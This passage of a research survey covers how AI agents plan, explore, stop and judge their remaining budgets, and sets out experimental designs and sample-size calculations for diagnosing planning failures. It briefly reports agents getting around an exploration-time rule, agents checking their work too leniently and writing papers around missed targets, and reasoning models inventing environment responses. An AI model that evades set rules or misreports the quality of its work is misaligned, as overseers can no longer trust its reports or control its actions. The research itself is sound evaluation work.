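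When the five agents could choose when to stop in the sequence game, they averaged between 18 and 25 tool calls, compared with 54 to 99 when the number of steps was fixed. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.4 points, which suggests that it stopped too early.

Stopping sooner did not always lower scores. In the genetics game, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher. Stopping early does no harm if the agent would have learned nothing from further experiments, although a better agent would have learned more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in both the grid and genetics games when it could choose when to stop. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had given it too few steps. But it made fewer tool calls when it had the choice, 72 instead of 79 on the grid and 33 instead of 69 in genetics. These counts include notes and calculations as well as experiments,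 so they aren't conclusive, but they make it doubtful that Gemini gained by exploring more.

The team also varied the step limit for one model, GLM-4.5, from 25 to 150, with 32 runs at each setting. The model did best in the genetics game with 25 steps. On the grid, its score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and was 6.6 with 150, a difference that could be due to chance.

Memory may explain why more steps didn't help. The scaffold kept no more than the 200 most recent messages, and the longest genetics runs averaged 352 tool calls, so the agent would have lost the results of its early experiments while it was still trying to infer the rules. Luo and colleagues found that longer runs became more productive when the scaffold cleared the history before it filled up and prompted the agent to reread its notes. The extra steps might therefore have helped an agent that could still refer to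 its early results.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GLM-4.5 no step limit and varied the number of hidden rules in the grid game. The agent's score fell from 34 percent with one rule to 6 percent with five. The researchers attribute this mainly to the difficulty of reasoning over a long run. But the agent may also have explored too little as the problem grew, since it made 46 tool calls for one rule and only 88 for five, or about 18 per rule. This comparison is crude because the agent can test several letters in one experiment.

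### Comparing long and short runs after the fact

The latest evidence on scientific research, from October 2026, is observational. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues set no time limit for the agents that wrote follow-up papers. Each time an agent ended its session, up to five times, the scaffold reopened it and prompted the agent to say whether the work was complete.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of submissions. The abstract and results give 135, which is correct for nine agents and 15 problems. Two later passages give 105, which would fit seven agents. The description of the experiment also names only seven models, so those passages may come from an earlier draft.

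When different agents worked on the same problem, the ones that took longer tended to meet fewer of the scientists' criteria. The association was −0.32 on Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1. If we ignore ties, the longer run did worse in about two of every three pairs. But the slow agents were also among the weakest, so the comparison mixes the effect of time with the ability of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a median running time of 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

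Comparing runs by the same agent removes that problem, and the association almost disappears (−0.06, 95 percent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14). This comparison could still hide a benefit from extra time, because a hard task can both take longer and lead to a worse paper. Lee and colleagues found no sign that longer runs produced better papers, but they did not test the effect of having an agent work longer on the same task.

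The trajectories are better evidence of whether bad time management was to blame. These agents had no deadline to misjudge, yet they still stopped before their work met the requirements. In 58 of the 64 trajectories the researchers inspected, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised a shortfall but reported it or accepted a worse solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its new method had missed its targets and then wrote the paper around that result, a decision that a better sense of time would not have changed.

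### Estimating what a task still needs

An agent with a limited budget has to know roughly how much of it the rest of the job will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first recorded complete runs without a budget limit. Then, for each turn, they replayed the run up to that point and asked the same model to estimate a range for the tokens, money or other resources it still needed. The model could also declare the task impossible.

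In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. The models that did best on the tasks weren't reliably the best at estimating what the tasks would require, since success accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in how well models judged whether a task was still feasible.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run at the first prediction of "impossible" would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

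An agent that underestimates the remaining work will tend to explore for too long and start the main job too late. That would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's research run, which had only a few hundred dollars left when the agent began writing the paper. But nobody asked the agent to estimate the cost of finishing, so we can't tell whether it misjudged the budget or found nothing worth scaling up.

Agents often overestimate how long a task will take before they start it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to predict how many minutes each task would take, then compared the predictions with separate runs in which the agents weren't asked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated 83 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 66 percent and Fable 63 percent. The median prediction was 15 minutes for all three, but their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes, respectively.

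The two findings could both hold even for the same model and task. Suppose an agent expects to write 10,000 tokens at 8 tokens a second, and so predicts about 21 minutes. If it actually writes 20,000 tokens at 80 a second, it will finish in about 4 minutes, having underestimated the tokens by half and overestimated the time fivefold. An agent with separate limits on money and time could therefore be too optimistic about money and too pessimistic about time.

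In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Claude Opus 4.8 forecast how long it would need to rebuild various programs. It predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of them, but the actual times ranged from 10 minutes to almost three hours. If the model's forecasts barely depend on the task, the 42 hours it scheduled for exploration in the personas project are weak evidence of how much exploration the project needed.

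Agents estimated elapsed time much more accurately when their transcripts contained timestamps and other clues. Removing these clues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4. A scaffold that drops timestamps when it condenses a long history could make an agent worse at managing its time without affecting how well it plans.

### Leaving the budget to the scaffold

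The scaffold can also do the budgeting itself. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, describe a research system in which one model writes and revises plans and a coding agent carries them out. The scaffold stores the plans as a tree and decides whether to test a new plan or develop an old one. Among branches it has already tested, it chooses each with a probability proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the branch's average score so far, between 0 and 1. The exponent depends on the budget:

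$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right)$$

Here $r$ is the share of the token budget that remains. Suppose one branch has an average score of 0.8 and another 0.6.

| Budget left | $\alpha$ | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 57% |
| 50% | 2 | 64% |
| 20% | 5 | 81% |
| 10% | 10 | 95% |

The scaffold spreads its early attempts across many branches and concentrates on the best one towards the end because, as in the three-approach job, information is less valuable when there is less time left to use it.

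Across 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3 percent higher than that of AutoResearch, a simpler system that builds each attempt on its current best version. PrimeScientist also made 50.6 percent fewer attempts with the same token budget, though part of that reduction may reflect the tokens it used for planning. A comparison that kept the rest of the system the same is more informative. In that comparison, the adjustable exponent did better overall than fixed exponents, random choice or always taking the best branch.

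But the coding agent never learns how much of the overall budget remains, so the result doesn't show that agents can pace themselves. The budget also covers only tokens, so it would not have protected the TabPFN agent, which nearly ran out of money for experiments with most of its model budget unspent.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a fixed time limit does better if it uses some of that time to choose what to run. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine-learning tasks, and each task was repeated ten times. The ordinary version wrote one new program at a time and ran it. A second version wrote 15 candidates and chose one by reading their code and the earlier results. A third also ran pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing. If the agent submitted its findings with plenty of pilot time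 left, the scaffold prompted it to run more experiments.

| How the agent chose what to run | Average score (1 = best published result) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0.684 |
| By reading | 0.711 |
| By reading and pilot experiments | 0.729 |

The pilots counted towards the 24 hours, so the version that ran them started slowly and caught up later. Both new versions reached the ordinary agent's final score after about 15 hours. Since the model and the rest of the scaffold stayed the same, this is good evidence that the ordinary agent put too little effort into choosing what to run. The pilots had no clear advantage over careful reading, since a randomly chosen run from either new version had about a 59 percent chance of beating an ordinary run on the same task.

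In separate tests on past runs, the pilots did help GPT-5 choose between candidates. The researchers showed the model pairs whose eventual results differed clearly and asked it to pick the better one. With five minutes of experiments, it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.4 percent for the best method that relied on reading alone. Quick tests can therefore be useful for ranking ideas, even though a single failed test is a poor reason to abandon one. Testing on a sample instead of the full data to save time made the choice less reliable, and removing parts of the training procedure that a candidate relied on made it much worse. Accuracy rose to 82.8 percent with 30 minutes of experiments and only to 84.0 percent with four hours, so Foster and colleagues kept the pilots in the main experiment to five minutes.

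## How to run an experiment that tells the two failures apart

A trajectory records only the plan that the agent followed, so it can't show whether more or less planning would have been better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, raise a similar objection to most published explanations of why agents fail. A person or a model reads a finished run and names the failure, but reading alone can't separate a cause from something that happened alongside it. They propose changing one thing and running the agent again. For planning, that means varying how much the agent plans, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the result.

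### Tasks with a graded score and several workable strategies

The tasks need a score with many levels, because a mediocre strategy can be enough to pass a pass-or-fail test. They also need several strategies that work but differ in value, and ideally the experimenter knows those values. In one task, JafariRaviz and colleagues had models search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. The models often settled near a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget around it. The researchers could recognise this as a mistake because they knew where the highest point was.

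In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) used known values to separate poor search from poor judgment. Their agents had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants, and at each turn could test a new variant or retest an old one. The researchers split each agent's final shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best variant that exists and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it finally picked. If the best variant is worth 8.8, the best one measured is worth 7.9 and the agent picks one worth 7.6, the exploration loss is 0.9 and the selection loss is 0.3.

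On an artificial landscape, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 percent of their measurements to retest variants they had already measured. Their exploration loss was 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for a simple scripted rule, but they chose almost perfectly among the few variants they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 percent of its measurements on retests. It explored about as well as the rule but lost more at selection (0.38 against 0.23), because it often relied on a single lucky reading. The four models' final picks averaged between 7.62 and 7.76, so the final scores alone would not have been enough to tell the two failures apart.

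These tasks have a fixed budget and one clear measure of success, so they are only partly open-ended and are best for checking that the method works. The experiment should then include research or engineering projects with a numerical score, where the experimenter has to estimate the value of each strategy by trying it.

### Three levels of planning and two task lengths

The experimenter fixes the model, scaffold, tools and total budget, then assigns each run at random to one of three groups:

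- **Low planning:** the agent chooses an approach within the first 2 percent of the budget and keeps to it.
- **Free planning:** the agent gets no instruction about planning, only neutral text of similar length.
- **High planning:** the agent tests at least three approaches on the same data, using at least 30 percent of the budget, before it chooses.

The percentages are examples that should be adjusted after a pilot study. All planning has to count against the budget, because otherwise the experiment would not measure most of the harm from over-planning.

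Agents in the low group should still be able to reason about individual steps, unlike the agents that never planned in the study by Paglieri and colleagues. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) isolates planning better by varying only how many steps an agent plans before it acts. On well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole job in advance and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned step by step, and they used fewer tokens.

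Each group does short and long versions of the same kind of task, where length means the number of dependent steps. The individual steps should be equally hard in both versions, and the budget should grow in proportion to the length.

A pilot can also show whether the step limit is too low. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, raised the limit from 20 steps to 40. Claude Opus 5 had rarely reached the 20-step limit, and its pass rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached it in 89 percent of rounds, and its pass rate rose from 3 to 13 percent. With 40 steps, Gemini still ran out in 44 percent of rounds, partly because it reread files and repeated commands.

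The scaffold should restart any agent that quits with budget left, so that early stopping isn't confused with planning too much or too little. A smaller set of runs without restarts will show how much quitting early lowers performance.

### Checking that the agents obeyed

Agents may ignore instructions about planning. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study got around a rule about exploration time, so counting tests is safer than counting hours. A program can use the tool calls and saved files to check whether an agent tried three approaches on the same data before it began the main work.

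Runs that don't follow the assigned procedure should stay in their assigned group. An agent might skip exploration when a task is going badly, so dropping those runs would bias the comparison. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, kept such runs in a study of customer-service tasks, where some conversations ended before the agent received its plan. The plan raised success by 7.2 percentage points with every run included and by 7.5 points without the affected pairs.

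An effect is also harder to detect when agents don't follow the planning instruction. Suppose high planning raises success by 15 points, but only half of the agents comply. The groups will then differ by about 7.5 points, and the experiment will need roughly four times as many runs to detect the difference. Dividing 7.5 by the compliance rate gives the full 15-point effect, provided that the instruction affects the result only by changing how much the agent plans.

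### Copying a run at chosen moments

The randomised groups show whether more planning helps on average. Finding out whether an agent was wrong to settle at hour five requires copying its run at hour five. The experimenter saves the files, the agent's context and the state of its environment, then starts two copies with the same remaining budget. One has to stay with its leading approach, while the other has to spend a set share of the remaining budget on alternatives before it chooses. After several such pairs, the value of further planning at moment $t$ is

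$$\Delta_t = \bar{S}_{plan}(t) - \bar{S}_{commit}(t)$$

where $\bar{S}_{plan}(t)$ and $\bar{S}_{commit}(t)$ are the average final scores of the two kinds of copy. This estimates the planning advantage minus its cost.

If the original agent had settled and $\Delta_t$ is positive, the agent committed too early. If the agent was still planning and $\Delta_t$ is negative, it was over-planning.

The copies need to run to the end. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a small model, in which one branch kept its current commitment and the other adopted a new one. Keeping the old commitment won in 90 percent of 384 cases, but each branch took only one step and looked one step further. A new plan takes effort now and brings benefits later, so such a short test may favour keeping the old commitment.

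The experimenter should also choose in advance when to copy, for example at 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent of the budget and when the agent starts its main work. Copying only when an agent looks stuck would miss bad decisions that looked fine at the time. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the effect of an intervention at every step.

One pair of runs can't establish what an action caused, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) cautions. In its example, a coding agent read a test file and fixed a bug, while its copy read the documentation and failed, but either result could have been luck. In *RippleCP* (2026), also about coding agents, the difference between two copies could change sign when the researchers repeated the comparison. They reran unstable comparisons and kept the contradictory results. Copying was quick, taking about 4 seconds to save a state and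 10 seconds to restore one.

A run restored from a saved state may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a set of tool-use tasks. A fixed program chose the actions, so no difference could come from a model. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

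An experimenter should let some copies of the agent continue without new instructions and compare them with the original. A model that runs on another company's servers may respond differently to the same request, so the comparison has to use averages over several runs. The saved states in *RippleCP* didn't include active processes, so it is simplest to copy a research agent between experiments, when no jobs are running.

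### Trying the strategies the agent rejected

To find out how well the other options would have worked, the experimenter asks the agent before a run starts to list every approach it is considering, and experts add others. The same kind of agent then carries out each approach several times with the full budget.

Comparing the agent's choice with the best result from all these attempts would exaggerate how much the agent loses by choosing badly. Suppose that four strategies are equally good and each succeeds half the time. At least one of four independent attempts will succeed 94 percent of the time, so perfect choice appears to add 44 percentage points when it adds nothing. Oota and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried every planning style on every task. For one model on the household tasks, picking the successful style for each task seemed to add 24 points over always using the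 best single style. But when they gave the best style extra attempts, the remaining gap was between −2.5 and +2.7 points across three sets of tasks. To guard against this problem, an experimenter can use half of the runs to identify the best strategy and the other half to estimate how well it works.

The agent chose badly if its own list included a better strategy, but it may have lacked ideas if only the experts thought of one. Karim and Keon tested a similar explanation by giving a list of untried variants to the three models that retested too much, and all three then retested less. A summary of past readings and a note on how the landscape worked each changed the retesting share by at most five points. On one real protein dataset, two of these models had tried an average of only 2.4 and 3.9 different variants per run. With the list, their final picks closed most of the gap to the scripted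 rule, so they had been short of candidates worth trying.

The same test could help resolve the disagreement about the research agents. When an agent settles on an approach, the experimenter gives one copy of the agent a list of approaches it hasn't tried. An agent that lacked ideas should try some of them, while one that is locked into its current approach should find reasons to dismiss them.

### Supplying an expert plan

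Giving the agent an expert plan removes the choice of strategy, so any remaining shortfall comes mostly from execution. The plan can even draw on hindsight, because this step tests how well the agent carries out a good strategy. The experimenter still has to check that the agent followed the plan.

Extra text can affect an agent regardless of its content. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared handwritten plans with the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. The agent scored 7.2 points higher with the plans than with the shuffled text, with a 90 percent interval of 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. That fits the idea that planning helps more on longer jobs, but the comparison is exploratory and splits only 23 tasks into two groups.

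The reverse experiment keeps execution fixed and varies exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), different models explored an environment before they knew the task, and the same small model then carried out every task. Any difference in the results therefore came from the exploration. Poor exploration could make the later work worse.

### What each failure should look like

The table shows the expected results if an agent has only one problem. "Little change" means little compared with the effects in the other rows.

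| Failure | High planning instead of low | Copy that keeps planning | Rejected strategies | Expert plan | Restart after quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-planning | Lower score | Does worse while the original is still planning | No better than the chosen one | Some gain, from effort saved | Little change |
| Early commitment | Higher score | Does better after the original has settled | At least one is clearly better | Large gain | Little change, as the agent resumes the same strategy |
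| Early stopping | Little change | Little change | No better than the chosen one | Little change | Higher score |
| Weak execution | Little change | Little change | All score poorly when this agent carries them out | Little change | Little change |
| Poor judgment of evidence | Little change, despite more tests | Little change | A better one is among those it has tested | Large gain | Little change |

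Early commitment and poor judgment of evidence are the hardest to tell apart, because an expert plan helps with both. An agent that committed early never tested the better strategy properly, whereas an agent with poor judgment tested it and still chose another. Giving the agent's test results to a statistical program or an expert will show whether those results supported a better choice.

One agent can also over-plan short tasks and commit early on long ones. Suppose that its success rates are as follows.

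| | Low planning | Free planning | High planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| Long tasks | 30% | 31% | 45% |
| Average | 45% | 41.5% | 47.5% |

An agent left to itself plans too much on short tasks, where it does almost as badly as one that has to plan a lot, and too little on long tasks, where it does about as badly as one that has to commit at once. Averaged over both lengths, high planning beats low planning by only 2.5 points, so someone who saw only the average might conclude that planning hardly matters.

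### A metric that detects errors from actions alone

Some failures can be seen without access to an agent's reasoning. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a metric that separates failures to explore from failures to exploit, meaning to use what the agent already knows.

The agent moves around a grid and has to find subtasks and complete them in the right order. It learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Each subtask's name is a random code, so the agent can't use general knowledge to infer the order. At each step, a program works out which destinations would be useful.

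| Situation | Useful destinations | Type of error if the move is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| No known subtask is ready | Unvisited cells the agent knows it can reach | Exploration |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other subtasks are ready and no reachable cell is unvisited | Those subtasks | Exploitation |
| Other subtasks are ready and some reachable cells are unvisited | Either | Both |

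A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule isn't enough when useful destinations lie in opposite directions, because every step towards one of them counts as progress and the agent could pace back and forth forever. The metric therefore also tracks a "stale score" for the path since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a subtask:

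$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of independent loops in that path. The term $e_t$ counts crossings between the same two neighbouring cells after the first two, which are allowed because even an efficient explorer sometimes has to enter a dead end and come back. The term $n_t$ counts visits to the same cell after the first two. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error.

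Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored, then goes right, back to the middle, left, and back to the middle. It is now in the middle for the third time, so $n_t$ rises to 1 and the program records an error. If the agent goes right again, it crosses between the middle and right cells for the third time. This raises $e_t$ to 1 and $S_t$ to 2, so the program records another error.

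Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, while the equivalent figure for exploitation errors was 0.6 percent. The design of the task explains part of this difference, because an agent can't complete subtasks it hasn't found.

You can't tell what caused a high exploration error rate from the rate alone. When the scaffold gave GPT-4.1 an organised summary of what it had already seen, its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and success rate rose from 63 to 93 percent. The summary contained no new information, so much of what looked like poor exploration was trouble keeping track of the map.

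The metric detects wasted moves but can miss both over-planning and under-planning. An agent that reasons for an hour before each perfect move over-plans but makes no errors. When exploring and completing a known subtask are both useful, the metric counts neither as an error, even if one would be much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, although Gemini explored more in the second half. The metric also needs a complete map of the task, which nobody has for a research project.

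### A test of whether an agent uses its abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do as well on a whole task as their ability on its parts would predict. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a typical error of 10 percent.

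In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors there and used them to simulate the tower task. The simulation added one of these errors to each block's true height, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height. After 10,000 repetitions, the average showed how well the model should do if it measured as carefully as it could. The goal-directedness score is

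$$GD = \frac{R_{actual} - R_{random}}{R_{predicted} - R_{random}}$$

where $R_{actual}$ is the model's average result, $R_{random}$ is the average result of random choices, and $R_{predicted}$ is the simulated result. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17.2 cm and the model's towers average 16.1 cm, the score is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited ability allows.

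Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task, and most then failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without taking more. Context length didn't explain the drop. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the predicted level.

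In a planning experiment, this test can rule out lack of ability as the reason for a poor result. But the experimenter can't tell from a low score alone which planning failure occurred. An agent that kept measuring until its budget ran out would also do worse than predicted, so the experimenter has to count the measurements as well. The prediction will be too low if the agent makes little effort on the separate parts.

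The test works only if a task divides into parts and the agent knows how they fit together, so it suits an engineering job better than a search for a new research idea. The results are dated, since the models are from early 2025 and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose that low planning gives a success rate of 40 percent and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 55 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the "power"). The number of independent runs in each group is

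$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.40$ and $p_2 = 0.55$ are the success rates and $\bar{p} = 0.475$ is their average. The values $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. Putting in the numbers gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.706 + 0.842 \times 0.698)^2}{0.15^2} = \frac{3.888}{0.0225} \approx 173$$

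Two groups therefore need 346 runs. At the research projects' model budget of $3,000 per run, these would cost about $1 million, so most of the experiment has to use cheaper tasks.

A graded score can reduce the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the rule that each group needs about $16 \times sd^2/gap^2$ runs, where $sd$ is the standard deviation between runs and $gap$ is the difference to detect. For a gap of 15 points, a pass-or-fail result near these success rates has a standard deviation of about 49 points, which again gives roughly 173 runs per group. If a graded score has a standard deviation of only 25 points, 45 runs per group are enough to detect the same gap.

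Copied runs may also need fewer pairs, because both copies share the same task and the same early luck. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives a formula for the reduction. If results from the two kinds of copy have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of pairs is multiplied by $1 - \rho$. With a correlation of 0.4, the number falls from 173 pairs to 104. If the results are uncorrelated, it stays the same.

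Many pairs from a few tasks provide less evidence than the same number from different tasks, since planning may help on one task and hurt on another. With $m$ pairs per task and a correlation of $r$ between their differences, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. With ten pairs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 104 pairs to about 290. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, had calculated that it needed 92 runs per group. It then ran each task 13 times, and this factor was between 2.4 and 12.4. The study concluded that having only 36 tasks limited the strength of its evidence.

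Testing whether the effect of planning changes with task length takes about four times as many runs as the simple comparison, because the estimate combines four uncertain success rates instead of two. Detecting a 15-point difference between the effect on short tasks and the effect on long ones takes about 340 runs in each of four groups, or 1,360 in total.

A complete reversal is easier to detect. In the example above, high planning lowers success by 10 points on short tasks and raises it by 15 on long ones, so the two effects differ by 25 points. Detecting that difference takes about 119 runs per group, or 476 in total. Confirming each effect separately would take more runs, because the 10-point drop on short tasks needs 388 per group.

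### What could still mislead the experimenter

A model that judges trajectories may mistake cautious language for planning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a design, not yet run, in which a judge model may prepare and check the material but never scores the outcome. The judge must first pass a test on 400 artificial errors and 200 passages that people have labelled. At least 90 percent of the errors it reports must be real, and it must find at least 85 percent of those present. A planning experiment could likewise use a judge to locate the moment when an agent settles, while a program, or a person who doesn't know which group the agent is in, scores the result.

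Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, which can make long planning look harmful. Randomly assigning how much agents plan removes this bias among tasks of the same length. Comparing short tasks with long ones is harder because errors compound as a task goes on. Giving some agents an expert plan at both lengths shows how much of the drop in success on longer tasks comes from execution.

Many developers hide their models' reasoning, so an agent in the low-planning group may still plan without the experimenter seeing it. The experimenter can roughly check for this by counting the reasoning tokens before the first action. If the low group uses as many as the high group, the instruction may have changed only the visible planning. With an open model, the experimenter can also force an early answer, as Okcu and colleagues did, to see when the model's preference stops changing.

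Graders can favour one kind of agent by rewarding caution or boldness. Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters by valuing each change to an agent as

$$NV = V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C$$

where $V$ is the value of a success, $\Delta P$ the rise in the success rate, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong result, $\Delta F$ the fall in the rate of such mistakes, and $\Delta C$ the added cost. In their pooled results, a handwritten plan raised success by 10.2 points and cut wrongly accepted results by 8.1. A final check by the same model raised success by 2.3 points and cut wrongly accepted results by 37.3. If a success is worth $1, the plan is the better addition when a wrongly accepted result costs less than about 27 cents, and the check is better when it costs more.

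The same could happen with research papers. A grader who mainly punishes false claims will prefer an agent that commits to a safe, narrow result, while one who rewards ambition will prefer an agent that keeps looking for something better. The experimenter should set the grading weights before the first run and report successes and false claims separately. Agents should also be allowed to report that they found nothing, for a score they know in advance, so that an agent without a good result doesn't have to defend a weak one.
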